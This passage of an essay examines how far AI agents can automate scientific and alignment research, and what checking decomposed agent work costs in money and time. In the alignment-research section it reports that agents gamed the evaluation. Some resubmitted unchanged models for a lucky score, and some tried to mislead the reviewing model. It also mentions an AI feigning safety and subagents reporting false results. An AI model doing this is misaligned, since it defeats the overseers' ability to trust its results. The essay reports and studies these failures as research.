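The co-scientist's best-known success involved José Penadés's group at Imperial College London, which had spent about ten years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The group had found, but not yet published, that this DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. However, the researchers had given it a 2023 paper in which the group had already reported that such DNA takes viral tails. The system still had to infer that the tails come from different viruses, but people had found the question and made most of the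 observations.

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also interprets results. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. After people tested these drugs on cells in dishes, Robin analysed the measurements, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, worked best. People did all the laboratory work, and nobody has shown that ripasudil helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

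Its successor, Kosmos, can work for up to 12 hours on one question. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check a small sample of statements from its reports. The scientists judged about 86% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, and 82% of those based on published papers. The figure was only 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, which is the integrator's part of the work.

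### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced a finding that agents made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for unusual examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents searched in parallel for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, examined about 3,500 more closely and selected 20. One agent noticed a pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

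This search is easy to divide because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without knowing about the rest. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities that those features don't cover. An expert would notice these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The session records show that the agent recognised the repeats by looking at the DNA itself.

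Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished doctoral research had described "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. If any of that research influenced the model, the agents did less of the work than it seems. The session records can show how an agent reached the finding, but not everything the model had learned beforehand.

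Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that had already described part of the system, namely an enzyme of this kind in one virus and the stretch of DNA next to it. The new claim is that the repeats, the enzyme and a nearby gene belong together and form a family of similar systems.

Comparing the agents' 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be misleading, because the 21 hours cover only a computer search. People at Anthropic chose the type of enzyme, did all the laboratory work and interpreted the results, and they still don't know what the system does. An agent may deserve credit for noticing the pattern, but that was an early step in understanding it.

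### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. Two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of an AI paper that was not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments, and could delegate work to subagents. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

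The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this question had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research.

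The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours. After a few signals didn't work, it concluded that no useful signal existed, and it kept to that conclusion although 110 hours remained.

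Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the authors later found. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among dozens of minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The agents had the necessary criticism but lacked the judgement to see which parts mattered. That judgement resembles the tacit knowledge of weapons designers, who learned what to worry about by working with experienced colleagues.

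Checking narrow facts went better. Subagents reported false or misleading results in five cases, and the agent in charge caught all five before they reached the final paper.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model or its software. They didn't test the strongest models available, which may do better.

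OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the everyday work of the company's researchers, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and only where the outcome was clear. A one-line correction counts the same as a decision that saved the project. The figure also excludes choosing the task and deciding what to do with the result, which OpenAI says people still do.

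Planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This suggests that people still do most of the planning, although a plan also takes fewer words than the program that carries it out.

### Alignment research with a score

Agents did much better in a study where they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. This is the closest experiment so far to automated alignment research as a pivotal task.

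For each kind of behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier attempts. The agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and a separate model checked the code against the paper. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour. An evaluator tested the result and posted the score where all five agents could see it.

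On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

Raising honesty from 60% to 80%, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. For two tests with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving its score on one test and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

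The leading method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases on a further test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

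Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. When there is a good way to score results, agents may not need a person to choose their direction. Before the runs, people still had to choose the ten problems, select tests that measured each one in several ways, and hide one test from the agents. When agents optimised only a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

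In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This gives hope that a trusted model could help align a stronger one. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agents had been improving it against the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

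The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. None of the cheats became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that every problem already had tests. It would be much harder to measure whether an AI is pretending to be safe until it has enough power, and nobody can write a benchmark for an unforeseen failure. Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each attempt would then take far longer than half an hour, and safety research could fall behind research that makes AI more capable.

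### When nobody can understand the whole

One proposal is for people to choose the tests, agents to search for methods, and people to refine the best ones. This could keep people in charge for a while, but the agents already produce more methods than anyone can check by rerunning them. People therefore read the short papers near the top of the ranking and rely on the tests to have ranked the right ones highly.

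Scientists can often work this way without much risk. A protein designer doesn't need to understand how AlphaFold reached a prediction, because laboratory tests show whether the protein binds. An integrator can know very little about how each part works if there is a good test of the whole and time to try again.

Where no such test exists, the person has to rely on judgement, and the agents' work may make that judgement harder. One reviewer in the Kirgis study could not quickly tell what was important in a paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. The agents could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, and neither they nor the people might notice a systematic error in it.

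A group of people can keep more in mind than one person can. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest proofs in mathematics, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But one part depended on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

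The specialists understood each other's fields well enough to find and repair the gap, so people still integrated a proof that no individual could fully check. But they had two decades, and they had written most of the proof themselves. People overseeing AI research would have to learn the subject from work they hadn't done, while the agents kept adding to it.

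## What decomposition costs in money and time

The mathematicians who repaired the classification could take two decades because the wait harmed nobody. A project to end the acute risk period has a deadline, since another developer may build a dangerous AI first. Splitting the work affects how much developers pay for computing, how long they take to finish, and how many hours people spend checking.

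### A tree with 1,111,111 calls

If one call delegates to ten others, each of those delegates to ten more, and so on through six levels, the tree has one call at the top, a million at the bottom, and 1,111,111 in total. At ten cents per call, the whole tree costs about $111,000, less than Sumner spent translating Bun.

If a person spends two minutes reviewing each call, the review takes about 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $1.85 million, nearly 17 times the cost of the calls. Cheaper models would barely lower the total, because they don't shorten the review.

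A hundred reviewers could finish in about nine weeks, but each would see only 1% of the pieces. A better way to save time is to automate the checks at the bottom, where 90% of the calls are. If a test or proof checker can verify those, people need to review only the 111,111 calls that split questions and combine answers. This would take about 3,700 hours, or just under two working years. Reviewing only the top three levels would take less than four hours and cover the most important decisions about how to split the project, but would miss errors further down.

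### Seven minutes or two years

Suppose also that each call does one minute of work, apart from waiting for answers. Running the calls one after another would take 772 days. If the subtasks don't depend on each other and a million calls can run at once, the whole tree takes seven minutes, because any path from top to bottom has only seven calls. If only 1,000 calls can run at once, it takes at least 18.5 hours.

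Subtasks that depend on one another remove much of this advantage. Suppose whenever a call delegates ten subtasks, five of them need the answers to the other five. Each delegating call then waits for two rounds of work instead of one. A call just above the bottom takes three minutes, the one above it takes seven, and the top call takes 127 minutes. With three rounds at every level, the tree takes about 18 hours. If each of the ten subtasks needs the answer to the one before, the tree takes 772 days again, however many computers the developers have.

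Work outside the computer can be slower still. If a molecular design needs 40 experiments in a row and each takes a week, the project takes at least 40 weeks, even if the AI calls between experiments are instant.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents that search for information. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent couldn't redirect the subagents while they worked, and it had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

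The 90% saving comes from doing the searches at the same time instead of in turn. It doesn't mean that a team is ten times faster than a single agent. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) reports that teams often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computing in total. The company thinks the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness, not speed. In the documentation for its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic advises against using teams of agents for sequential tasks, edits to the same file or work with many dependencies.

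### Fifteen times as many tokens as a chat

Anthropic's 2025 account is also the source of a widely repeated figure, that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, in which a person asks a model questions. Kim and colleagues cite the figure without saying that the comparison is with chats. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many as single agents. This ratio is rough, because people probably give multi-agent systems harder questions.

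In a more useful comparison, Anthropic's 2026 article reports that teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, because they repeated background information for each agent, sent messages to coordinate, and summarised results before passing them on. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives a figure of about seven times for teams whose members plan before they act. It describes token use as roughly proportional to the number of agents, so no single multiple applies to every team. Kim and colleagues measured overheads from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones.

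Some of the extra tokens improve the answers. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. In one task, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. But on a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from using more computing power rather than from dividing the work well.

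These teams were also designed to be useful rather than to keep every call under close supervision. If a team uses four times as many tokens as a single agent, running every step three times for a vote raises that to twelve times as many, not including the cost of reviewers.

Splitting can also save money when it lets developers use a smaller model. If the smaller model costs a tenth as much per token and the team uses four times as many tokens, the work costs 40% as much as it would with the larger model. MAKER ran on an inexpensive model, and its cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. Anthropic recommends cheaper models for subagents but doesn't report how much this saves.

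A second saving comes from shorter conversations. An agent normally rereads its whole conversation each time it acts. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, one agent working for 40 turns reads 820,000 tokens in total. Four agents working for ten turns each would read a combined 220,000, if they don't need each other's notes. Developers pay a lower rate for text that the system has recently processed, so the saving in money is smaller. The measured overheads suggest that coordination usually costs more than this saves, but a large job made of separate pieces, such as checking thousands of unrelated programs, could be an exception.

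### Distillation and the record it discards

Christiano proposed distillation to avoid the cost of running an enormous tree of calls for each question. If each call consults ten copies of the latest model and each new model imitates the result perfectly, then after six rounds a single call can do the work of the whole 1,111,111-call tree.

Suppose the developers use 100,000 practice questions in each round. Each question needs only 11 calls, so six rounds need 6.6 million calls and cost about $660,000, plus training. This is as much as running the full tree six times, but afterwards each new question costs about ten cents and takes one minute, even if the tree's steps depended on each other.

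Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* gives some support for this remedy. It reports that developers can already reproduce most or all of a model's performance cheaply by training an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. Copying skills that a model learned through trial and error is much cheaper than repeating the trial and error. This evidence is about copying one model into another, though, and doesn't show that a single call can do the work of a million-call tree.

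This saving means that people can no longer inspect the reasoning piece by piece. They can ask the fast model to split its answer into ten subquestions and check those, but the pieces may show a different route to the answer from the one the model took. They can also run the full tree on occasional questions and compare the results. Doing this for one question in a thousand would add an average of $111 to a ten-cent answer, and would miss a model that misbehaved only on rare, important questions.

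### When reviewers can't keep up

At one software company, AI produced work faster than people could check it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of the company's pull requests, made by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

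The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

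Human review also became less thorough. The share of requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful review without extending it to the extra requests.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in follow-up fixes. This is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, and automated review may have caught many errors. But those measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain, and a deliberately hidden addition might not prompt a fix for years. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on how much its developers could use.

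Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than tenfold per pull request. The increase in total AI spending was probably smaller, because the figures leave out Cursor, another AI tool that many developers still used at the start of that period.

Reports from other reviewers suggest that the problem is not limited to this company. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational said that AI-written code had increased the burden of review, which could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Most of the reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests. At the extreme, the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

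All these reviewers worked under commercial pressure. A safety project could instead refuse any piece until somebody had checked it properly, but it would then move only as fast as its reviewers, and its leaders would also be tempted to approve work unread whenever a rival seemed close.

### From overhead to months behind

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily cause delay, because developers with enough computers can run the extra calls at the same time. A bigger problem is that a carefully checked system may be limited to shorter tasks than an unchecked one. Researchers often measure an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the delay is

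doubling time × log₂(rivals' task length / checked system's task length)

Suppose rivals' agents can do tasks that take a person 32 hours, and the checked system can manage only eight-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks that rivals' agents can do doubles every four months, the checked system is two doublings, or eight months, behind.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time close to four months, but other estimates differ. The table shows how the delay changes with the doubling time and with the length of task the checked system can handle.

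| Task length doubles every | Limited to half of rivals' length | Limited to a quarter | Limited to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a safety method set a leading company back eight months, the company would be about four months behind people using open models without that method. This comparison is rough because a gap in general ability may not equal a gap in task length, and because most users of open models have far less computing power than a leading company.

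The calculation also assumes that the checked system improves as fast as its rivals and can always handle tasks a fixed fraction as long as theirs. If longer tasks are harder to split, the fraction will shrink and the delay will grow. If the steps are known in advance, as in the Towers of Hanoi, splitting can let a system handle longer tasks than a single agent can, so there may be no delay. The fraction of one quarter is only an illustration, and the true figure probably varies widely between cyber defence and alignment research.

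A careful developer that is behind can still end the acute risk period before a catastrophe happens, because the two may require different abilities. With a limit of a quarter, the developer can act first if the longest task it needs to complete is less than a quarter as long as the tasks an AI must manage to be dangerous. This is a stricter version of Carlsmith's "sweet spot", because the AI has to be able to help early enough to make up for the delay from checking it. The developer also needs time to finish the project once its system is capable of it, and human review could use up much of that time.

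### Could a slowdown buy the time?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an extra year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

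Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for companies to police themselves. Auditors alone don't slow AI development.

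OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and in late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The August pause was much shorter than an eight-month delay. A careful company that pauses also falls further behind unless its rivals stop too.

Even a slowdown that every developer joined would not necessarily help a decomposed project. If the doubling time for task length rose from four months to eight, a system limited to a quarter of its rivals' task length would still be two doublings behind, so its delay would grow from eight months to sixteen. The slowdown would postpone the checked system's useful abilities as well as its rivals' dangerous ones.

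The extra time would help with work that doesn't depend on a stronger model. In a year, about 18 full-time reviewers could check every call in the million-call tree, and a laboratory could run 50 week-long experiments in a row. Researchers could also look for better ways to split tasks and automate checks. If they raised the length of task the checked system can handle from a quarter of what rival systems can handle to half, it would be one doubling behind instead of two. Its delay would then be four months instead of eight once development returned to its earlier pace.
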